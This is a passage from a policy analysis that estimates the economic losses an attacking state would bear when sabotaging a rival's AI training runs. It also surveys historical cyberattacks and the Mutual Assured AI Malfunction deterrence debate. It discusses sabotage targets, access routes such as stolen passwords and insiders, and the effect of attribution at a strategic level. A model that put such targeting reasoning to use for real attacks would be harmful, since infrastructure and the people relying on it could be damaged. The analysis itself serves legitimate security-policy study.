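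The last row of the table is probably the most relevant to sabotage of a training run. Suppose an intruder signs in with a stolen password and deletes one developer's saved copies of a model. The attack uses no self-copying code and reveals no software flaw to the victim, so the harm can't spread this way even if both countries use identical chips and programs. The attacker could be hurt only through customers, shared buildings or investments.

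Costly spread is rare. Johansmeyer lists 24 major cyber catastrophes since 1998 and finds only three state operations that caused losses of $800 million or more: NotPetya, WannaCry and a worm called Yaha, which he attributes to India. We can't tell from the list how many narrow operations stayed within their targets, because they may have gone unnoticed. It does include the most expensive cases of attackers losing control, and all of them involved code that copied itself.

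## Add up the losses: a worked estimate in both directions

An attack can cost the attacker's own companies money through customers, suppliers, shared buildings, investments or code that spreads beyond its target. A government would have to add up these losses before comparing them with what the attack would gain. Most of the inputs to that sum are guesses.

### The formula

Blowback is the sum of the losses at every affected company in the attacker's country, plus an allowance for code that escapes:

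E = Σ (d × t × u) + q × W

E is the same blowback as in the inequality B > P + N + E. Σ means the sum of d × t × u for all the companies.

- **d** is a company's daily dependence, the money it would lose each day if it had no substitute for the attacked site or product. For a seller this is lost profit, not lost sales.
- **t** is the number of days the company actually goes without, after its stocks run out.
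- **u** is the share of the loss that it can't avoid by finding another supplier or customer, or make up later.
- **q** is the probability that malicious code spreads to the attacker's country.
- **W** is the loss there if it does.

Suppose an American server maker buys parts from a Chinese factory, and an American attack stops the factory for 30 days. Without the parts, the server maker would lose $10,000 of profit a day. It has ten days of parts in its warehouse and can buy three-quarters of what it needs elsewhere for the other 20 days, so it loses $10,000 × 20 × 0.25 = $50,000.

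Investors count too. If Americans own a tenth of the company that the United States attacks, they bear a tenth of its loss.

### Three sites, each halted for 30 days

The sites in the cases below are the same size and differ only in location and ownership. In each case, the attacker uses a stolen password to shut the site down for 30 days without damaging the equipment. Tenants keep paying rent, so they bear the cost of the lost computing. All inputs in the table are assumed.

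| Assumed input | Value |
|---|---|
| Size of each site | 10,000 accelerators |
| Value of computing | $2 per accelerator per hour |
| American companies waiting for the Chinese developer's next model | 100, each of which would save $50,000 a month |
| Share of that saving they lose if the model is late | 50 percent |
| American ownership of the Chinese developer | 10 percent (Chinese investors own the rest) |
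| American tenants at the Southeast Asian site | 1,000 accelerators before the November 2026 rule, 7,000 after |
| Chinese tenants at the Southeast Asian site | 9,000 accelerators before the rule, 750 after |
| Share of lost computing that tenants can't replace | 50 percent for Americans, 100 percent for Chinese |
| Chinese parts sold to the American site | $40,000 a day, with a 40 percent profit margin |
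| Share of those orders lost, not just delayed | 10 percent |
| Chinese ownership of the American site's owner | 1 percent |
| Probability that code spreads | Zero |

At $2 an hour, a full site's computing is worth $480,000 a day, or $14.4 million over 30 days.

**A Chinese site with domestic chips.** The United States halts a training run on Huawei accelerators inside China. No American company sells the site anything or rents space there. But the developer's next model comes out a month late, and the American companies waiting for it lose 100 × $50,000 × 0.5 = $2.5 million in savings. American investors bear a tenth of the developer's $14.4 million loss, or about $1.4 million. American losses total about $3.9 million.

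**A Southeast Asian site with American chips.** The same developer trains on Nvidia chips in Malaysia instead, in a building with a Malaysian owner and a Singaporean operator. Before the rule, an American attack costs American companies $2.5 million because the model is late and $1.3 million through their investments. American tenants lose another $0.7 million of computing that they can't replace. Nvidia loses nothing, since the operator has already paid for the chips, so the total is about $4.5 million.

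After the rule, most Chinese tenants have left and American ones have taken 70 percent of the space, the share that Aolani, the Singaporean cloud company, is aiming for. An American attack on the building would now cost Americans about $5.1 million and would not stop any large Chinese training run. If the Chinese developer has moved its run to the mainland, halting it there costs $3.9 million. In that case, the rule lowers the cost of stopping the run by about $0.6 million, or 13 percent, which is a very small reduction for such a large separation of tenants.

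The rule makes far more difference to what China would lose by attacking the same building. Before the rule, Chinese investors would bear 90 percent of the developer's $13 million loss, or $11.7 million. After it, Chinese firms can still rent up to about 750 H200s without a license, and they would lose about $1 million. These figures are for the case where the Chinese tenants leave. If Washington grants the operator a license to keep them, the rule doesn't change the losses in either direction.

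**An American site with Chinese suppliers.** If China halts a training run in the United States, the site's Chinese suppliers lose $40,000 × 0.4 × 30 × 0.1 = $48,000 and Chinese investors in the owner lose $144,000, for a total of about $0.2 million. The figure for parts is the weakest guess in the table, but it hardly matters, because even if the suppliers lost every order for the month and saved no costs, they would lose only $1.2 million.

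| Attack | Loss to the attacker's own economy |
|---|---|
| United States halts the run in China | $3.9 million |
| United States halts the run in Southeast Asia, before the rule | $4.5 million |
| United States halts the Southeast Asian site after the Chinese developer has left | $5.1 million |
| China halts the Southeast Asian site, before the rule | $11.7 million |
| China halts the Southeast Asian site, after the rule | $1.0 million |
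| China halts the American site | $0.2 million |

### Which inputs change the answer

The next table changes one input at a time for the American attack on the Chinese site.

| Change | American loss |
|---|---|
| None | $3.9 million |
| Computing is worth $4 an hour | $5.4 million |
| The outage lasts 90 days | $11.8 million |
| The attack uses a flaw in shared software, with a 1 percent chance of spreading and costing Americans $1 billion | $13.9 million |
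| 10,000 American companies are waiting for the model | $251 million |

The price of computing barely matters. The length of the outage matters more, but the 90-day figure is probably too high because companies would find substitutes as the weeks passed.

The number of American users is unknown and could change the result completely. Surveying American companies could improve this estimate more than studying Chinese data centers.

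Whether the code would escape is just as uncertain. A 10 percent chance of a $5 billion loss would add $500 million, more than everything else in the table combined. A loss that size is plausible, since NotPetya cost the drugmaker Merck alone at least $670 million, but there is no good way to estimate its probability.

In Southeast Asia, the American loss also depends on who owns the building. If an American company operated the site and its tenants stopped paying during the outage, the company would lose $14.4 million in rent. With the delayed model, the American loss would be $16.9 million instead of $4.5 million.

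### A ceiling from Nvidia's accounts

Published sales can reduce the guesswork for a single company. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the 91 days to October 25, 2026, or about $26 million a day. If an attack had stopped all those sales for 30 days and Nvidia had never recovered them, it would have lost about $0.8 billion in revenue, which is what the whole company took in about every 15 hours that quarter. At Nvidia's reported gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter, its gross profit would have fallen by about $0.6 billion.

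An attack on one data center would cost Nvidia much less. Assuming the ten or so Chinese companies that Washington had cleared bought equal amounts, losing one for 30 days would cost Nvidia $79 million in revenue. Nvidia would lose that revenue only if the customer canceled its orders, and a company whose chips are intact has little reason to do that.

Now that the shipments have ended, the ceiling is zero. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion next quarter, plus or minus 3 percent, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). That 3 percent is $3.9 billion, more than a whole quarter's licensed sales.

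This ceiling leaves out Nvidia's other sales to Chinese customers. Nvidia's total revenue from Chinese customers averaged about $1.6 billion per 30 days in the year to January 2026, and an attack on AI developers alone would not stop all of it.

### When the attacker's economy gains

The formula includes only losses, but an attack can also bring the attacker's companies new business. If G is the gain from that business, the net loss is E − G, and a negative result means the attacker's economy gains overall.

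Suppose a fire destroys the 10,000 chips at the Southeast Asian site before the rule, and the Singaporean operator orders the same number again. At an assumed $25,000 each, the order is worth $250 million, and Nvidia would make about $187 million in gross profit at its current margin. That is far more than the $4.5 million a halt would cost American companies, although a fire would keep the site closed for longer and might leave American banks with bad loans.

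But Nvidia gains this money only if it has spare chips to sell. According to the AI software firm VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, the cloud providers were sold out and Nvidia's installed chips were fully in use. In a shortage, the operator's order just replaces another customer's, so Nvidia earns about the same as before. A shortage therefore pushes both E and G toward zero.

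The losses also depend on who pays for the replacements. If the operator were American, it would spend $250 million to get back what it had, and $187 million of that would be profit for Nvidia. The United States as a whole would be about $63 million worse off, not counting the lost rent. The new rule also complicates the reorder, since a Singaporean operator now needs an American license to bring advanced chips into Malaysia.

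The victim's competitors might gain too. If a Chinese developer falls behind, its customers may move to American models, and American developers may be able to charge more. The gain would be largest where the Chinese and American developers sold similar models at similar prices.

### Testing the gain against January 2025

If a rival's setback helps American companies, its success should hurt them, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 seems to fit that pattern. Share prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27, after figures on the model's popularity and outside analyses had circulated. Nvidia fell 17.0 percent and an index of semiconductor shares fell 9.1 percent, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts Nvidia's loss of market value on January 27 at about $589 billion, the largest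 one-day loss in stock market history.

But most American stocks rose that day, and the Dow Jones gained 0.7 percent, the Milwaukee Independent reported. The S&P 500, which gives more weight to the largest companies, fell 1.5 percent. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that American companies more exposed to generative AI before the release gained 1.2 percent relative to less exposed ones. The effect was stronger for companies short of money and for those with confidential information to protect, which fits the idea that a free model they could run themselves made AI cheaper to adopt.

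DeepSeek's success therefore hurt American companies that sell chips and helped some that use AI. A setback for DeepSeek might do the opposite, and whether the country gained would depend on which effect was larger. The S&P 500 fell on January 27 after DeepSeek's success, which suggests that a setback would benefit American shareholders overall. This is the best evidence for such a gain, but there are several reasons to doubt it.

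DeepSeek first blamed attacks for its service trouble late in the morning of the same day, New York time, but this small setback didn't help Nvidia's shares. Fortune (2025) reported that they were down 15 percent in the morning and 17 percent for the day. Investors may have expected the disruption to be short. They were also reacting partly to DeepSeek's claims of very cheap training, and an attack on its servers could not disprove those claims or undo the release of its model weights.

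The reaction was also unusual. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases of leading models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. In the days around these releases, companies whose shares were most sensitive to AI use outperformed the least sensitive on average. If a new model usually raises the value of AI companies, stopping a release could lower it.

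The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 had a smaller effect on Nvidia, whose shares fell 4.6 percent. Shares fell most at AI laboratories that competed directly with Moonshot and had no comparably strong other businesses. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, which all develop their own models, had no significant losses. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* interprets this as news about how many developers could supply a good model at a given price. If that is right, an attack on Moonshot would mostly help companies that sell similar models, some of which are Chinese.

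Washington's November 2026 limits on rented computing set Chinese AI back much more than a short outage would, and American chip shares fell on the news. AMD, Micron and Broadcom lost between 4 and 7.6 percent on November 16, according to Asianet Newsable's *Chip Stocks Ease Overnight After Selloff On New US Chip Restrictions*. This isn't a clean test either, because the limits also took customers away from chip sellers, which sabotaging one training run would not do, and Nvidia's chief executive had resigned days earlier.

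When Chinese developers lose American computing, part of the benefit goes to the Chinese companies that sell them a substitute. In *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump*, Latiff and Kok report that shares in the Chinese foundry SMIC rose 7 percent on November 17, while Alibaba fell 5 percent and Tencent 3 percent. By December 1, shares in Chinese companies that supply AI chipmakers had risen sharply, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*.

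American developers of closed models may still gain from a Chinese setback. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, thought that open-source AI would be weaker without Nvidia's support and that Anthropic could end up closer to a monopoly. This is a forecast, and no one has measured such a gain after an attack. The evidence supports setting G above zero for direct competitors, but not for the American economy as a whole.

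### Common errors

- **Counting revenue as loss.** Using revenue for Nvidia's ceiling, instead of gross profit, would overstate it by a third.
- **Ignoring stocks.** An analyst who forgot the American server maker's ten days of parts would put its loss at $75,000 instead of $50,000.
- **Ignoring substitutes.** Without other suppliers, the same server maker would lose $200,000.
- **Counting dependencies that don't transmit.** An estimate for one halted training run should include none of TSMC's sales, although companies in both countries buy from it.
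- **Adding share prices to lost profits.** A company's shares fall because investors expect it to earn less, so counting both counts the same loss twice. Prices can also be badly wrong. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was more than twice what it had been a year earlier, despite the panic over DeepSeek.
- **Treating allies' losses as nothing.** If the Southeast Asian site's tenants stopped paying before the rule, its Singaporean operator would lose $14.4 million, while American companies would lose about $2.5 million. The operator's loss isn't blowback, but it belongs in N, the attacker's loss of standing. Losses abroad can also spread well beyond the site. When Washington announced the November rule, two Malaysian companies that build data center infrastructure, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, lost nearly 20 percent of their value in a day, and several suppliers in Japan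 and Taiwan fell by more than 5 percent. Those countries' governments would have reason to object to an attack that did similar damage.

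## Judge whether the loss would restrain a government

Halting one training run in China would cost American companies about $3.9 million, under the worked estimate's assumptions. But a president or party leader, rather than those companies, decides whether to attack, and may care a great deal about the loss or not at all.

The inequality B > P + N + E assumes that a government counts every dollar its companies lose. Multiplying the blowback by a weight, w, removes that assumption:

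B > P + N + w × E

The weight w is zero for a government that ignores its companies, and may be above 1 for one that depends on a powerful industry's support. When E is $3.9 million, even a w of 10 adds only $39 million to the cost of attacking. The weight matters more for attacks that could cost billions, such as one on TSMC.

### Losses that governments have already accepted

Washington and Beijing have both knowingly hurt their own companies for security reasons. When the Trump administration required a license for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, more than a thousand times the estimated American loss from halting one Chinese run. In 2026 Beijing kept most of the H200s out of mainland China even though its developers were short of chips. Governments that accept losses that large are unlikely to call off an operation over a few million dollars.

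Companies can sometimes change a government's mind. Jensen Huang had argued for years that Nvidia should sell to China, and the administration let H20 sales resume within months. But Huang knew about the rule he opposed. Governments don't warn companies about covert operations, so Harvey, the American company that built a model on Kimi K3, couldn't object in advance to sabotage against Moonshot. The government would consider Harvey's losses only if an official happened to raise them.

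### Cases in which officials held back

In 2009, the Chinese army wanted to sell dollar reserves to punish the United States, and the central bank objected because of the economic cost. The bank was in a strong position because it managed the reserves and could work out what a sale would cost. An intelligence service could sabotage a data center without asking a central bank, and even an economist might struggle to name the companies that would lose money.

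Nye thinks different parts of a government often see the same risk differently. He suggests that some Chinese military hackers may judge the costs of a cyberattack differently from officials who manage the economy, and he makes a similar comparison between Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry. So a government whose economic ministries must approve sabotage will probably give more weight to blowback than one that leaves the decision to its spies.

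Around the same time, some writers applied this reasoning to cyberattacks. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) quoted the journalist Shane Harris, who thought China presumably had no interest in crippling Wall Street because it owned much of it. An owner loses directly when its property fails, but the argument is much weaker for an AI data center. If Chinese investors own 1 percent of the company that runs an American site, as the worked estimate assumed, they bear only 1 percent of the company's loss.

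The 2003 Iraqi case is closer to AI sabotage because officials were considering a cyberattack. The New York Times' *Halted '03 Iraq plan illustrates U.S. fear of cyberwar risk* (2009) reported that the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies planned to freeze billions of dollars in Saddam Hussein's bank accounts and cripple his government's finances before the invasion. Bush administration officials feared the damage would spread across the Middle East to Europe and perhaps to the United States. Nextgov's *The cyberwar plan, not just a defensive game* (2009) reported more specifically that planners backed off when they realized the Iraqi banks' networks were connected to banks in France.

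The officials apparently thought the attack itself would work. *U.S. Weighs Risks of Civilian Harm in Cyberwarfare* (Markoff and Shanker, 2009), a longer version of the Times report, quotes a senior official who had worked at the Pentagon: "We knew we could pull it off – we had the tools." The plan never won approval.

The harm officials feared would have spread through connected networks, not through lost trade with Iraq. Separate AI industries could still share such links, including Linux. But sabotage with a stolen password releases no code, so the fear that stopped the plan against Iraq wouldn't apply.

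The case is weaker evidence for blowback than it first appears. Most of the expected damage would have fallen on other countries, and the United States was only a possible victim. InternetNews' *Cyber War Could Cause Global Collateral Damage* quotes an expert who thought the worry was damage outside Iraq, including to foreign companies that did business there. Losses to French banks count mainly toward N, the attacker's loss of standing. Washington also lost little by giving up the attack, because it was about to invade Iraq anyway. The account comes largely from officials speaking six years later.

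A government may also hold back when its own economy has almost nothing to lose. According to IEEE Spectrum's *US Considered Opening Pandora's Cyber Warfare Box for Libyan Campaign*, American officials in 2011 considered a cyberattack on the Libyan air defenses that threatened allied aircraft, but worried about the precedent, the time it would take to prepare and whether they would have to inform Congress. These concerns were not economic, so they would remain even if the attacker's economy were completely separate from the victim's.

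**Mistaken fears.** Officials act on the blowback they expect, which may differ from what would happen. Nye cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who pointed out that imaginary dangers can deter too. His example is Britain's fear that German bombers would destroy London as soon as war began. The American planners of the attack on Iraq's banks may also have overestimated the danger, though nobody can check. Decoupling could therefore weaken restraint more than it reduces the real harm, if leaders come to believe that the two economies no longer affect each other.

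### Intrusions that went ahead despite heavy trade

Trade has not kept China out of American infrastructure. Nye mentions reports dating back to 2011 of Russian and Chinese malware in the American power grid. In February 2024 American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years and was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. The United States and China traded hundreds of billions of dollars of goods a year throughout this period.

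These intrusions show that trade doesn't stop a government from preparing an attack. They are weaker evidence about whether it would carry one out, since planting code in a power company doesn't cut off electricity or hurt China's exporters. Nye also considers whether the intruders wanted Americans to find the code, as a warning not to attack them, though he notes that such capable states can usually hide better when they want to.

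No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, and there are two good explanations. The first is entanglement, meaning that the attacker would also be hurt by the damage. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director whom Nye quotes, said he didn't really worry about China doing catastrophic damage and worried more about weaker states with "nothing to lose". This is the strongest case for entanglement, since it explains why the most capable attackers have been among the most restrained. The second explanation is fear of American retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and that no rival seems to want to test how destructive that would have to be.

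**Commercial theft.** The history of Chinese commercial hacking separates the two explanations better than the grid does. China stole American companies' secrets for years while trading heavily with the United States. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with such theft, and in the summer of 2015 Washington signaled that it was considering sanctions. That September President Xi accepted a distinction between commercial and other spying that China had previously rejected. Nye thinks public accusation and the threat of sanctions seem to have changed China's stated policy, and perhaps its behavior. The trade seems to have influenced Beijing only when Washington threatened to restrict it.

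### What attack statistics can show

Comparing many pairs of countries might show whether those that trade more attack each other less. But Soesanto warns that research on cyber conflict relies on poor databases, and that researchers sometimes count phishing emails and even pings, the brief signals that check whether a computer is online, as cyberattacks. Such mistakes could reverse the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government launches 50 operations against its main trading partner, one of them disruptive and the rest spying, and 10 against a country it barely trades with, five of them disruptive. If every operation counts as an attack, trade appears to encourage attacks, even though the trading partner suffered fewer disruptive ones.

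Few disruptive attacks are publicly known. Nye's partial list for 2007 to 2016 has about nine prominent cases, and several involved countries that traded little, such as the United States with Iran or North Korea. The list also includes the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which many blamed on Russia, then still one of Ukraine's largest trading partners. These cases give slight support at best to the idea that economic ties restrain attacks, because hostile countries tend both to trade less and to attack more.

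A more useful test would compare attacks on particular industries before and after the two countries' companies stopped depending on each other. It would also need to account for rivalry, which can cause both the separation and the attacks. AI sabotage is too rare, or too well hidden, for such a test today.

### What else holds a government back

Trade in goods such as clothes and cars matters to a government deciding whether to sabotage a rival's AI mainly because the victim can cut off that trade in retaliation. If China halted a training run in Virginia, Chinese factories would still be shipping goods to American shops the next morning. Their sales would be at risk only if Washington identified the attacker and imposed tariffs or sanctions. That loss belongs in P, and separating the two countries' AI chips and models would not remove it.

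Trade also makes retaliation harder. Nye reports that some American companies worried that punishing China for commercial theft would bring reprisals against them, and decided it was cheaper to absorb the theft. A wider decoupling, beyond AI, would give those companies less reason to object to retaliation, so Washington's threats might become more believable. It would also leave Washington less trade to cut off, and nobody knows which effect would matter more.

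A limited attack may escalate if the victim misreads it. Nye cites Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, who argue that a small power failure could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much bigger or an accident during spying. A developer whose data center went offline would have the same trouble telling which it was, and its government might prepare for the worst.

**Lost intelligence access.** A government that can sabotage a rival's laboratory can often spy on it too. Sabotage may lead the victim to find the intruder and shut out both operations. Nye adds that a victim can punish an unknown attacker by publishing the attack code, which lets others fix the flaws it exploits. Spying may also achieve some of what sabotage would. If China copied an American model, it would narrow the American lead without stopping any machines, and no Chinese company would lose a customer.

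**Doubt about success.** Cyberattackers are often unsure what they have damaged, whereas photographs taken after an air raid show which buildings are still standing. A developer that lost a training run would have little reason to announce it, and the attacker might not know whether the developer had kept another copy.

These restraints differ in how much they depend on identifying the attacker. Suppose, with invented figures, that retaliation would cost a government $50 billion but it sees only a 10 percent chance of being caught, so the expected cost of retaliation is $5 billion. The blowback is the same whether or not anyone identifies the attacker, so it makes up a larger share of the cost of a secret attack than of an open one. This is the best reason to keep E in the calculation, though an E of a few million dollars is still negligible beside $5 billion.

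### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument that states will sabotage each other's AI pays little attention to whether they trade. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in their 2025 paper. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The argument runs as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could develop weapons that its rivals couldn't resist.
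2. Rivals would see this coming and would regard the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They would sabotage it, beginning with covert operations and moving to missile strikes if those failed.
4. Each state, expecting this, would hold back from trying to get superintelligence alone.

The name MAIM recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, under which nuclear powers threaten to punish an attack after it happens. A state following MAIM would instead disable a project before it could become a danger. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They argue that MAIM doesn't require anyone to identify the saboteur, because a developer that expects sabotage may hold back regardless of who would carry it out.

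The main warning sign would be what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the resulting standoff could be stable if governments discuss which projects they would attack, build data centers away from cities and let each other check what the machines are doing.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney splits the argument into three premises, each of which depends on the ones before it, and gives his own odds for each. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotage.

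| Premise | Odds | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70 percent | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60 percent | China wouldn't trust American promises to respect its sovereignty | China would fear escalation |
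| The United States backs down | 60 percent | The American public would care more about avoiding a nuclear war | Development might continue in protected or scattered sites |

Multiplying the odds gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. The figures are one researcher's judgments, but his list is useful because it gives the main reasons on each side. His reasons for China to hold back don't include harm to its own economy.

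The political scientist Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that rivals can see each other's AI progress. Governments can count chips and data centers, but progress also comes from better algorithms, as DeepSeek's R1 model showed when it surprised American officials in January 2025. Many laboratories work at once, and a breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it. A government could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles chips for an ordinary cloud service and Washington mistakes this for a race to superintelligence.

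Arnold also points out that spying to watch a rival looks much like spying to steal from it, so the watching could raise tensions. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, going from recursion to superintelligence takes months or years, which leaves time to respond. They add that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair reply to the claim that MAIM creates the danger, but MAIM's stability still depends on governments recognizing the right projects, and Hendrycks and Khoja offer mostly future inspection arrangements for doing so.

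Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country whose AI data centers are attacked could rebuild them or move training elsewhere. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a country's AI computing doubles every year, and an attack destroys half of it while new chips keep arriving on schedule. The country would then take about 16 months to reach twice its pre-attack computing, instead of 12. Destroying 90 percent would delay it by a little over six months. An attacker would have to destroy about five-sixths to cause the six-month delay in Delaney's second premise.

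The delay is much longer if the attacker also stops the chip factories. China could attack American data centers without disrupting its own chip supply, but to slow American AI for years it would probably have to disable TSMC, which also makes chips for Chinese phones and cars and for the optical modules that Chinese companies sell. SMIC is an easier target for the United States, because few American companies would suffer if its advanced lines stopped. Blowback is therefore more likely to restrain China than the United States from an attack that causes a long delay.

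Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project permanently, because it would show how seriously a rival took the project and force the developer to spend money on protection. They expect the threat of sabotage to steer developers away from the riskiest methods, above all recursion. If they are right, a delay of a few months could be worth causing, provided the governments used it to negotiate.

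Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If Beijing believed that Washington might respond this way, it might prefer to risk American dominance rather than attack. They also think a threat to attack a rival's AI is hard to make clearly, because a laboratory can add computing power gradually without crossing an obvious line, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable.

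*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, compares MAIM with standard conditions for deterrence, such as a clearly communicated red line and a believable threat. It concludes that MAIM in its present form does not meet the conditions for stability. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, argue that the threat of sabotage may give a state little reason to stop its project, because it loses the project whether it halts or is sabotaged.

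Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work, since rivals avoid attacking American infrastructure even though they don't know exactly what would bring a nuclear response. They also say that recursion is a definite red line for MAIM. They answer Rehman and colleagues by saying that a developer would still lose the money it spent on protection, and that a rival that hardened its sites and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This only partly solves the problem, because a government that believed superintelligence would bring it permanent dominance might gladly risk the money.

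### How much of this depends on blowback

The strongest form of MAIM barely depends on an attack hurting the attacker. If Chinese leaders believed that an American project would end their rule, they might accept the loss of hundreds of billions of dollars to stop it. Decoupling would change little, because they would gain more than they lost by attacking either way.

Blowback also matters little when the gain is small. A government that wanted only to help its companies sell more chatbots would risk retaliation and lost standing, and either risk would probably be enough to stop it. Decoupling could change the decision only when the gain falls between these extremes and the blowback is large compared with the other risks. An attack on a supplier that both countries need might cause that much blowback, but halting one training run would not.

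Nobody knows whether governments today feel anything close to the fear that MAIM describes. The danger depends on how far apart rivals are, and a rival only weeks behind has less reason to risk a war. In July, analysts thought Kimi K3 might have narrowed the American lead to weeks, but even that lead could become very large if AI began to improve itself quickly. Delaney notes that more influential people in China than in the United States appear to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If that doubt persists, Beijing may feel less threatened than MAIM assumes.

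By the reasoning behind MAIM, decoupling might be useful, because a threat to sabotage a dangerous project is more believable if carrying it out would do little harm to the state making the threat. Aaron Brantly's proposal for deliberate technical dependence, described in the background section, leads to the opposite view, that states should make attacks on each other more harmful to themselves. The two views differ on whether the attack or the project it would stop is the greater danger.

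### Separation can take away the attacker's access

An attacker needs a way in and enough knowledge of the target to predict the attack's effects. Nye lists networks, supply chains and insiders as the three main ways in. He notes that attackers often use electronic parts that move through factories around the world. A Chinese data center with Huawei chips and a Chinese operator would give American agencies fewer suppliers to work through, and they would know less about how it behaves because few Americans have used the equipment.

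The loss of access could matter far more than the fall in blowback. B is the value of a successful attack multiplied by the chance of success. Suppose success is worth $1 billion to Washington, and moving a Chinese training run from Malaysia to the mainland lowers the chance of success from 60 to 50 percent. B falls by $100 million. In the worked estimate, the same move lowered American blowback by about $0.6 million. Separation would then make the attack less attractive overall, even though the attack would hurt American companies less.

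Several things weaken this argument:

- Chinese operators still use Linux and PyTorch, which American agencies can study at home.
- A bribed employee can work in any building. Iran had kept the centrifuges that Stuxnet damaged off the internet, and the worm reached them anyway.
- New Chinese software may contain more undiscovered flaws than older products that millions of people have tested.

The argument also applies mostly to American attacks, because American suppliers built much of what Chinese developers have used, while Chinese companies never supplied the accelerators in American data centers. China could lose some access if Americans replaced Chinese network equipment, but Chinese spies don't need Chinese chips to exploit security at Western laboratories, which Arnold calls "shockingly lax".

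Losing secret ways to attack could make a violent attack more likely. A government that can't secretly interfere with a training run might do nothing, or it might consider a missile strike. Delaney accepts this logic when he lists policies for people who favor MAIM. One policy is for developers to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch each other and rely on cyberattacks instead of strikes.

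Separation could also make misjudgments more likely. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are already harder to infiltrate than Western ones, and that open models give outsiders a rare view of Chinese progress. If Beijing's proposed export rules reduced the number of open releases, American officials would know less about that progress. A frightened government that knows little about a rival's project may attack too early. Losing access can therefore increase the fear that prompts an attack, even as it makes the attack less likely to succeed.

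### Cutting off a rival can provoke it

In Nye's account the American embargo helped cause the attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the summer of 1941, when Washington froze Japanese assets and the oil stopped. Japan's reserves would last perhaps two years. Its leaders could give up their conquests in China, go to war while they still had fuel, or wait until the navy ran out, which the embargo had made the most dangerous choice.

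In the strongest version of this argument for AI, China still needs American chips and expects to fall further behind each year without them. The November 2026 limits on rented computing cut off much of the remaining supply. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the AI race would decide which country dominated the next century, they might conclude that attacking now was safer than attacking later. Ben Thompson's warning about TSMC uses the same reasoning.

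But the comparison has weaknesses. Oil is used up, while accelerators keep working for years after a country stops buying them. China also has a domestic supplier in Huawei, while Japan had very little oil. Most importantly, Japan went to war partly to seize oilfields in Southeast Asia. Destroying a data center in Virginia would not give China any chips, and invading Taiwan probably wouldn't give it a working TSMC. China could only hope to slow the United States down, and the calculation above suggests that even a very large attack on data centers might delay it by only a few months. Nye thinks Japan might have judged the costs better if it had understood how well the United States could recover.

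Events so far don't resemble 1941. Beijing answered the November rule with a threat of countermeasures, and the October 2025 dispute over rare earths ended in a truce. But both countries still had other suppliers and could negotiate, so these responses are weak evidence of how either would behave if it thought it was about to lose permanently.

It also matters who chooses the separation. When Beijing tells its companies to buy Huawei chips, it lowers its dependence without feeling threatened. If Washington cuts off Nvidia's chips instead, dependence may fall just as much, but Chinese leaders have a new grievance and perhaps a deadline for acting.

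Russia may be the more worrying case. It has no AI industry that can compete with the American or Chinese ones, so it has little to lose from damage to either. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state in that position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI projects or stealing their best models. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't otherwise compete.
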